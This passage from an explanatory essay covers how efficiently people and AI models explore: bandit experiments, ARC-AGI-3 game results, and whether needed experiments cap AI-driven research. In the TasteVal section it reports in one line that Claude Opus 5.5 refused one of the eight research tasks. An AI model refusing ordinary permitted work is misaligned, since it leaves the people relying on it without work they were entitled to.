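If the opening plays fully determine the choice, the player will choose the same machine both times. If the player instead picks the worse-looking machine at random with probability *p*, the two choices will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 32 percent for *p* = 0.2.

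The 65 students in the main analysis fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that what the player saw in the game explains at least 14 percent of the variability, with a plausible range of 5 to 29 percent. Up to 86 percent may be random, but that share also includes the effect of anything else that differed between the two games, such as where the player was looking.

Both kinds of noise grew with the horizon by about the same factor, which suggests that players may simply give less weight to payouts in longer games. That change alone could produce the whole increase, because halving the weight on the difference in payouts has the same effect on choices as doubling everything else in the score, including both kinds of noise.

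Some people hardly learn the task. Wang and Wilson excluded 15 of their 80 students because these students did not pick the better machine clearly more often than chance, even on the last choice of the longer games. Including them did not change the main results.

### The cost of exploring too much or too little

In *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, Ding, Feng and Rong (2022) studied games of 100 or 200 rounds, long enough for a player to settle on one arm. Each arm gave 1 point or nothing, with success rates of 0.4 and 0.5 in some games and 0.6 and 0.4 in others.

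In the main laboratory experiment, 123 students chose the arm with the better average so far in 64.7 percent of rounds, and only two of them chose it every time. If that arm were always the better one, choosing it that often would lose about 7 points over 100 rounds with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The real loss was probably somewhat larger, since the leading arm is sometimes the wrong one. Choosing at random would lose 10 points, and trying each arm ten times before keeping to the one with the better average would lose about 5.

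To measure exploration more precisely, Ding and colleagues give each arm the score

average reward + random shock / (number of pulls + 1)^α,

and assume that the player picks the arm with the highest score. The shock comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The number α says how fast exploration fades with experience. After nine pulls, the typical shock is 0.63 if α is 0.2, 0.32 if α is 0.5 and 0.01 if α is 2. At 0.5 the model is a form of Thompson sampling. For long horizons, they proved that regret grows as follows, apart from constants and, in the worst case, logarithms:

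| α | Regret on a fixed problem | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (log T)² | T^0.75 |
| 0.5 | log T | √T |
| Above 0.5 | Almost proportional to T | Almost proportional to T |

In the long run, exploring too little is much worse than exploring too much. A player with a low α keeps trying the worse arm long after the evidence is clear, but less and less often. A player with a high α may give up on the better arm after a few unlucky pulls and then take an extremely long time to return to it. In simulations with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and α = 2, about 15 percent of runs got stuck on the worse arm, which alone lowered the average score across all runs by about 3 points per 100 rounds.

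Short games leave less time to use what one learns, so the best α is generally above 0.5. For most of the students, α was lower than the value that would have maximised their expected reward, and for many it was below 0.5. The same tendency appeared in two online replications, one with 303 people, and in versions with practice rounds, higher pay or reminders of how many rounds were left.

The result depends partly on the model, which compares each student with the best value of α rather than with the Bayes-optimal policy, and counts careless choices as exploration. Ding and colleagues think the behaviour mixes deliberate exploration with random mistakes.

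### Limited computation

Several researchers have found that simple rules describe people better than the optimal policy does. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, cite two such findings, from Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2009) and Zhang and Yu (2013). Zhang and Yu's title, *Forgetful Bayes and Myopic Planning*, describes a learner that discounts old results and looks only a short way ahead.

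A suboptimal rule may still be the best one for a mind with limited resources. Psychologists call such behaviour resource-rational. Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for such rules among small computer programs, favouring those that were both short and effective.

Their search offers an explanation for the extra noise in the longer games of the Horizon Task. One successful program adds up the rewards from each machine, multiplies the difference between the totals by a constant, and uses the result to set the odds of choosing each machine. Suppose one machine pays 0.1 more per play and the constant is 5. After two plays of each machine, the program picks the better one 73 percent of the time. After five plays of each, it picks the better one 92 percent of the time, because the difference between the totals has grown.

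In a long game, later choices thus become more consistent on their own, so a small constant is enough. With only one free choice, a larger constant is worth having. Correa and colleagues count a program with a larger constant as more complex, so the best compromise is to choose more noisily at the start of a long game, as people do. This explanation depends on their way of counting complexity, and nobody has measured whether a larger constant takes more mental effort.

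Binz and Endres trained neural networks to play a two-armed bandit, each with a different penalty on complexity. They compared the networks with 44 people from Gershman's data, who had each played 20 games of ten choices. As a group, the networks described the choices better than Thompson sampling or UCB. Different people resembled networks with different penalties, which fits the idea that people differ in how much effort or experience they bring to the task, though it doesn't show that people learn their strategies the way the networks did.

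Risk aversion may also play a part. An α slightly below the best value makes very low scores less likely and reduces average reward only a little. But Ding and colleagues found that a noticeable share of their students explored so much that a higher α would have raised average reward and also made very low scores less likely.

### Expecting the world to change

A player who thinks the machines may change has a good reason to keep testing the worse one. Tversky and Edwards found direct evidence that such beliefs increase exploration, using a task in which people either observed what happened or bet on it. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* reports that people observed more often when they wrongly believed that the winning bet changed over time.

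This belief can't easily explain all the extra exploration. Wilson and colleagues told players that the machines stayed the same throughout a game, as did Ding and colleagues. Both teams also displayed the earlier results, so players did not have to rely on memory. Some players may still have acted from habit, since outside the laboratory restaurants change their cooks and shops change their prices.

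Changing payouts and noisy payouts can look alike, but they call for opposite responses. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, considers an arm whose mean drifts at random while each payout also contains noise. If the player's uncertainty about the mean has variance *P*, the drift adds variance *v* per round and the noise has variance *s*, one pull typically moves the player's estimate by

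(P + v) / √(P + v + s).

With *P* = 4, *s* = 4 and no drift, a pull typically moves the estimate by 1.4 points. Raising the noise variance to 64 reduces this to 0.5, and raising the drift variance to 12 instead increases it to 3.6. A pull is more useful when it moves the estimate more, because the player can stay with the arm if the estimate rises and leave if it falls.

Piray proved that drift never lowers the optimal exploration bonus for such an arm and noise never raises it. Standard versions of UCB and Thompson sampling explore more when either increases, because both drift and noise make the player less certain. People who mistake noise for change would therefore explore most where each result is least informative, while those who make the opposite mistake would explore too little when the payouts are moving fastest. Piray knew of no experiment that had tested these predictions in people.

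### A video game without familiar objects

People can use little of what they know when playing slot machines, so we can learn little from them about how efficiently people learn in familiar surroundings. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that knowledge helps by removing it piece by piece. In their game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. The researchers explained only the arrow keys and asked players to finish as fast as possible.

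Each version had 120 new players. The layout, the goal and the shortest route were always the same, but most versions changed how things looked:

| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which parts are platforms, ladders or empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
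| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everybody went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced both, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of monsters, slowed people down more than plain blocks did, so a wrong prior was worse than an uninformative one. The most valuable piece of knowledge was the very general idea that things which stand out from their surroundings are worth investigating.

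The last version may exaggerate the effect of prior knowledge, because its confusing pictures also made the game harder to see and remember. Many players said they could finish only by memorising it. But the version may also understate the effect, because many people gave up before the end, and the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. People with no relevant knowledge might have needed much longer than 20 minutes.

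In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. A learning program that started without people's prior knowledge and explored using a built-in form of curiosity needed about 4 million for either version.

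## How efficiently current AI systems explore

The learning program that needed 4 million key presses to finish a simple video game had none of the knowledge people bring to such games, but a language model starts with much of it. A language model can also explore without further training, because its prompt can include the results of its earlier actions. In 2024, most language models explored badly even in simple bandit problems. By September 2026, the best model could finish unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as a typical successful human player.

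### Language models in bandit problems

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five buttons. One button gave a point 60 percent of the time, and each of the others did so 40 percent of the time. The prompt described the task and included the results so far, and the model chose the next button.

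With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds. In more than 60 percent of the games, it pressed the best button a few times early on and then never again. Staying with a wrong button loses 0.2 points per round, or 100 points per game. With two other prompts, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. Pressing them equally often would lose 80 points per game, so a model that ignored its results would do better than one that settled on a wrong button.

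The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason before answering, and a summary of each button's average payoff and number of presses. Without the summary, the same model failed. This left open whether the models were bad at exploring or only bad at working out which button had paid best.

Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* To test exploitation, they gave models a finished record of results for five buttons and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the record got longer and the averages got closer together. GPT-5 mini was right every time. Some of the failures in 2024 therefore probably came from misreading the data.

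The newer models still had trouble when the best action depended on the situation. In one test, a model read a description of a room and chose what to do there, given a record of earlier choices and rewards. GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression, which picked the best action about 70 percent of the time even though the rewards weren't linear.

Harris and Slivkins tested exploration by having language models suggest which options were worth trying. There were 1,682 films to recommend to a user and only 1,000 rounds, so a policy that began by trying every film would run out of rounds. A language model picked ten films, and UCB then chose among them. UCB averaged about 735 points with films picked by the small model Mistral-7B, compared with 570 with ten random films. The models helped because they already had some information about the films.

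*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on two games from earlier psychology experiments. In Gershman's ten-round, two-armed game, people and models all had low regret, differing by about one wrong choice. In a 300-round version of Daw and colleagues' four-armed game, where the payouts drift, people had the lowest regret. The models tended to commit to an arm by about round 50, as UCB did, and adjusted only after the payouts had clearly changed.

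Reasoning before each choice reduced the models' regret considerably. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better in the game with drifting payouts than standard bandit policies, though those policies assume that payouts stay fixed. Even then, the models showed almost no directed exploration.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated α, which Ding and colleagues use to measure how fast exploration fades. The best value in long games is 0.5. GPT-4o mini's α was close to 0, so its choices stayed noisy however much it had learned. o3-mini's α was above 0.5, which means it settled on a choice too early. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

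### Games without instructions

In a bandit, the agent knows the rules and has to learn only the payouts. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, the agent has to discover the rules as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned before.

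The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent finding out what the keys do. For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = (human baseline / number of actions the AI took)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 percent. An AI that needed 100 actions would score 0 instead of the 1 percent given by the formula, because ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median. Scores are capped at 115 percent for a level and 100 percent for a game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has a third of the weight and the first has a fifteenth.

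To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each game once. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Until April 2026, it was the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the change was meant to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way to know better.

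The median leaves out everyone who didn't complete the level. In the 25 public games, people finished all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. An AI system that scores 100 percent therefore does better than a typical person.

### From below 1 percent to nearly 100

In March 2026 the best score by a leading model was 0.5 percent. An AI that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the human baseline, would have scored 6.7 percent. The scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows for July onwards:

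| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% (62.7% in the standard set-up) |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Some other new models were still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, released on November 5, scored 2.6 percent, although it scored 96.5 percent on the first ARC-AGI test, whose puzzles involve no exploration.

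ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra because the software around the model greatly affects the result. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score this way was 62.7 percent, at a cost of $26,098. The other set-up uses OpenAI features that keep the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condense long conversations. With these, Astra scored 99.9 percent for $18,817.

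In another run in the second set-up, Astra scored 98.6 percent at a cost of $17,332. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. That would be about 24 actions on a level where a typical successful player needs 50.

### Why the number of actions fell

An AI that beats the human baseline hasn't broken a lower bound, because the baseline isn't one. A player who already knew a game could finish it in some minimum number of actions, and the extra actions a new player takes correspond roughly to regret. ARC Prize found that even the best first attempts by people took more actions than this minimum. An AI can therefore take fewer actions than the median player and still need some extra actions to explore.

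These games also allow a good reasoner to learn very fast. Whether a patient recovers provides at most one bit of information, while a screen of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can hold up to 16,384 bits. Most of each screen is predictable from the previous one, but a single key press can show which object moves, how far it goes and what stops it. The rules don't involve chance, so the player rarely needs to repeat a test.

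Earlier models learned much less from the same screens. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) covers 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent respectively. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then use the paint to copy a pattern on the screen. In another game, it completed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory and got stuck on the second level.

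Astra, by contrast, kept notes in its own compact notation, recording the positions of objects, the rules and the planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, Astra wrote small models of each game, where trying a move doesn't count as an action. It searched these models for solutions and checked their predictions against what happened in the game.

Memory explains part of the improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept its reasoning between actions and condensed old material instead of cutting it. The regret bounds allow an agent to use everything it has observed. An agent that forgets its conclusions has to gather some of the same information again, so its regret can be far above the bound.

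Better prior knowledge may explain another part. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated failure, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved in general, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

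If systems needed less exploration because they had trained on similar games, that would also be consistent with the bounds, but the reduction would be smaller in tasks that don't resemble the training.

### Objections to counting actions

When ARC Prize introduced the games, it reported that people could solve 100 percent of them, while AI systems scored below 1 percent. The human figure means that at least two people had finished each game, whereas the AI score depends on efficiency. A person who finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25 percent on the AI scale, because it squares the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken. Without the squaring, the same person would score 50 percent. ARC Prize defends the squaring as a way to separate near-human play from trying many things blindly. But the squared score alone doesn't distinguish an AI that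 completed a few levels efficiently from one that completed many levels slowly.

The score also stops being informative at the top, because the caps give an AI that halves the human number of actions hardly any more credit than one that beats it slightly. The 51.7 percent figure is therefore a better indication of how well Astra explores than its score of nearly 100 percent.

Another objection is that counting actions ignores how much computation an AI does between them. The run with 51.7 percent fewer actions cost about $315 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It reports the cost of AI runs separately and argues that the number of actions measures how much experience the player needed. Counting only actions is reasonable for questions about regret, because the doctor's patients bear the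 consequences of each trial, however long the doctor thinks between trials.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised comparisons between Astra's score of 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two models had used different set-ups. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. TNW also noted that Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had argued in August that general settings available to every customer are fair, as long as nobody designed them for the test and the results state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both set-ups.

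### What designed games leave out

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. At least two people also solved each game, so a player never wastes effort looking for a solution that doesn't exist.

Mistakes in the games do little harm, because a player can restart the level and, in some games, undo single moves. This makes pressing an unknown key to see what it does a good way to learn. The same habit would be reckless in an environment with traps, and a low action count in these games isn't evidence that an agent would explore more cautiously there.

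They also have no random noise. If a key worked only some of the time, even a perfect reasoner would have to press it many times to learn how often it works. The bandit experiments did include noise, but they tested models older than Astra.

Finally, each action shows its result immediately, and nothing changes while the player thinks. If each result took a day to arrive, a level that takes a person 50 actions would take them 50 days. An AI that needed half as many actions would still take 25 days, unless it could run some of its tests at the same time.

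## What the bounds imply for the speed of AI-driven research

Forecasters disagree about how much research a very capable AI could do by thinking alone. Some hold that any intelligence must run experiments to find out what it doesn't know, so waiting for results will limit how fast science can go. Others think people run so many experiments mainly because they are slow to work out what existing data imply. The lower bounds support part of each view, but they don't imply a specific timeline.

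### Whether thought can replace experiments

The online essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how an environment works. Someone who knows the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre square is a good first move without playing a game. On this view, people usually learn by trial because it is the easiest way to discover the rules, and an AI that was much better at abstract reasoning would need it less.

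In reply to comments, the author accepts that some experiments may be necessary but denies that they must resemble the final product. In principle, an engineer could learn enough from small-scale tests, including tests that don't involve rockets, to build a rocket that works the first time. The author also mentions AlphaFold, a program that used existing data to largely solve the problem of predicting proteins' shapes. The data must therefore have contained the answer before anyone could extract it. The author suspects the same is true of nanotechnology, but calls this an informal judgement.

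One commenter answers with the example of an unfamiliar pinball machine. No intelligence could play it expertly from a photograph alone, because the photograph wouldn't show the table's irregularities and worn bumpers. But the commenter doesn't think thousands of games are necessary, because rolling the ball over the whole table from several directions and filming it would reveal most of what a player needs to know. The author agrees that sensors could supply this information.

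The two therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both expect a better reasoner to need fewer experiments, and both accept that it must get its information about the environment from somewhere. They disagree mainly about how much the existing data already settle. As in the proof of the Lai–Robbins theorem, if two pinball tables look the same in a photograph, the player will make the same first shot on both, even if the best shot is different. But if other evidence rules out one of the tables, the argument fails, just as prior knowledge can void the logarithmic bound.

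AlphaFold is good evidence that old data can contain undiscovered answers, but the protein structures it learned from came from decades of laboratory work. Another commenter points out that drug companies already use machine learning to choose promising molecules, yet most of these molecules still fail, usually in tests on rats and mice.

Some results are impossible to predict no matter how much data an agent has. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather forecasts are worse than guesses from historical averages. If the error doubled every day, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only ten days.

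Heninger and Johnson's argument about prediction applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power, which still can't replace every observation with a calculation. But it may not need to, because, as they note, the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable. An engineer designing a wing, for example, has to know how strong gusts can be but doesn't have to predict each one.

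### Searching a million candidates

The speed of research depends on how many experiments people can run, how well they choose them and how much they learn from each result. Suppose exactly one of 1,000,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist who tests them one at a time needs about 500,000 tests on average. Each early test provides almost no information, because the chemist already knows it will almost certainly fail.

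Now suppose the chemist can mix compounds, and a mixture kills the bacterium if it contains the right one. Testing a mixture of half the compounds eliminates half of them whatever the result. Twenty such tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A good theory that narrows the list to 1,000 compounds reduces the work further:

| Compounds still possible | Tests needed one at a time (average) | Tests needed with mixtures |
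|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 |

Prior knowledge is most useful when each experiment provides little information. The theory saves a chemist 499,500 tests if they can't mix compounds, but only ten if they can.

Relying on the theory is also riskier when the chemist tests compounds one at a time. If there is a 5 percent chance that the theory has wrongly excluded the right compound, the average number of tests rises from 500 to about 25,500, because the chemist occasionally has to search the other 999,000 compounds. With mixtures, the average rises only from 11 to 12, including a final test to confirm the answer.

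A more intelligent chemist could improve every part of this search except the time a test takes. Better theory shortens the list, and better design makes each test more informative. Better measurement can also reduce the number of tests. If one test could show which of 1,000 equal groups contains the right compound, two would be enough.

A test with only two possible results can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the possibilities, so no policy can guarantee finding one compound among a million in fewer than 20 such tests. If each result had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, identifying the right compound with 99 percent reliability would take at least about 37 tests on average. The chemistry may require many more. If the compounds destroy one another when mixed, and no other test covers many compounds at once, even a perfect reasoner has to test them one at a time.

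The 20 tests can run at the same time. The chemist can number the compounds in binary, with 20 digits each, and prepare one mixture for each digit position, containing every compound with a 1 in that position. Each result then gives one digit of the right compound's number. If a test takes a month, the search takes one month instead of 20. The long combination locks can't be searched this way, because each result determines what to try next.

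### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently people and AI models choose experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The person or model being tested describes an experiment, reads the results and designs the next one. A separate AI program writes the code and runs the experiment on a single processor. Everyone uses the same program, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time and last up to 120 hours.

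Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. A model's "compute multiplier" is the processor time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of processor time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The average covers seven tasks because the model refused the eighth. Multipliers often differed greatly between tasks, so the average doesn't mean Opus 5.5 beat the best expert on every task. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person.

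Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models now reach an expert's result much faster, but their ability to go beyond it has grown more slowly.

The tasks are easier to learn from than much real research because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

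Even on these tasks, models handled noise worse than the best experts. In the strongest human attempts, experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement.

Models also mostly combined or adapted known methods. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a major component new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

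TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, but in real research choosing the problem can matter more than choosing the experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher and 50 percent for guessing.

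*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so they would also penalise a model for a good idea that people had missed.

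### Predicting results instead of waiting for them

An agent that can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability on 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal attempts. They gave each model a description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, and asked it to predict the new score. To compare tasks, they divided the prediction error by the typical change from one score to the next.

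Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. No predictor could reach zero error, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Based on nine runs each of 24 experiments, even someone who knew each experiment's true average score would have an estimated error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they will close 90 percent of it by October 2030.

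An agent whose error was at this minimum would have little reason to run such an experiment, since the result would differ from its prediction only by chance. But the models relied on results from earlier experiments, so their predictions can replace only some experiments. The average also gives no extra weight to surprising results, which are often the most valuable. A model could predict 99 routine experiments almost perfectly and miss the one that would have changed the direction of the research.

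More thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5 keep reasoning while it waited for results. It often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment early. It used processor time 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. This version also cost 53 percent more in total.

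It is still unknown how close Opus 5.5 is to the smallest possible number of experiments. TasteVal, like ARC-AGI-3, compares models with people, and human performance is not a lower bound.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

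These estimates are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 for the speedup, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

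If the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers have probably become much more than twice as fast, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the pace of improvement in methods grows as the square root of the pace of work, so the work would have to go four to nine times as fast.

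Cotra suggests that doing everything a researcher does about ten times as fast may currently only double the rate of progress, because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner and have to work harder for the next ones. Much of the difference between the speedup in work and the speedup in progress comes from the need to test ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks experiments explain even more. When researchers become faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their ideas. Counting this increase separately would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

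(research work)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Multiplying the work by ten then speeds up progress by a factor of about 3.5, while multiplying both by ten speeds it up by a factor of ten.

Both models assume that extra work can always make up for a lack of experiments, though with diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple version, a millionfold increase in work with no extra computing power would speed up the discovery of better methods by a factor of a thousand. Such speedups can't continue indefinitely if each discovery needs a minimum number of experiments. If finding the right compound takes at least 20 tests, a chemist who already finds it in 20 can't get down to ten by thinking harder. Nobody knows how close AI research is to such a limit, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

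### Mathematics and drug trials

Mathematics shows how fast AI can advance when it rarely has to wait for the outside world. The axioms already determine whether a proof is correct, and a proof checker can confirm it with some computation. A failed attempt harms nobody, and checking the same proof again always gives the same result.

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, 2026, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. The difficulty of the search was computational, and the lower bounds on exploration don't limit computation.

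A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, 2026). Even at this late stage of testing, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

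Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and six to test it in people. An AI that found the drug in a day would cut the total from ten years to six. It could also choose drugs that are more likely to work. If one drug in ten passes its trials, a company needs ten candidates on average for each success. Raising the success rate to one in two would cut this to two candidates, but each successful trial would still take six years.

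To shorten the trial, the AI would need a faster way to measure the result. An early blood test might predict how well a patient's lungs will work a year later, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against patients' later lung function. Existing records could provide that evidence if the new drug affects the body in a familiar way. If the drug works by an entirely new mechanism, researchers may have to wait for the lung results from patients who take it.

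AI research lies between these cases. Its experiments run on computers, so a company can speed them up by buying more machines, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. But training a large model takes far more computing power than checking a proof, and the result can vary by chance.

### From a theorem to a date

A lower bound can show that some experiments are necessary, but it counts decisions or observations, not years. If a project needs 1,000 experiments in sequence, it takes 2.7 years at one per day, 42 days at one per hour, and a week at one every ten minutes. Faster equipment can therefore greatly shorten the project even though the bound still holds.

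The theorems also assume a class of possible problems and a required guarantee. A research team may know that its problem is easier than the hardest in the class, or accept a 10 percent chance of failure. If the team cares only about the final discovery, best-arm identification is a better model than regret.

Lower bounds also don't measure how wasteful current research is. If people now run 100 times as many experiments as necessary, an AI could in principle run 99 percent fewer, but if they run only twice as many, it could cut only half. The pinball commenter contrasts an AI that could compress 500 years of research into five weeks with one that would need 50 years. These speeds differ by a factor of about 500, and both are consistent with experiments being unavoidable.

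Forecasts therefore depend on measurements of how experiments affect progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI could automate its own development. With the trend in TasteVal included, the probability that better research judgement alone would make progress faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues, models improve equally fast at choosing problems, and small experiments are representative of large ones.

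In an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whether progress can sustain itself depends directly on the cost of experiments. If AI does all the research, choosing experiments better can make progress self-sustaining under most of the model's plausible assumptions. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, progress can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget.

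The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. That progress is strong evidence that AI can reason its way to major discoveries, but weaker evidence about fields where AI has to wait for experiments. Even if Patel is right about expertise, an AI as good as the best medical researcher in 2030 would still have to wait for the results of its trials.

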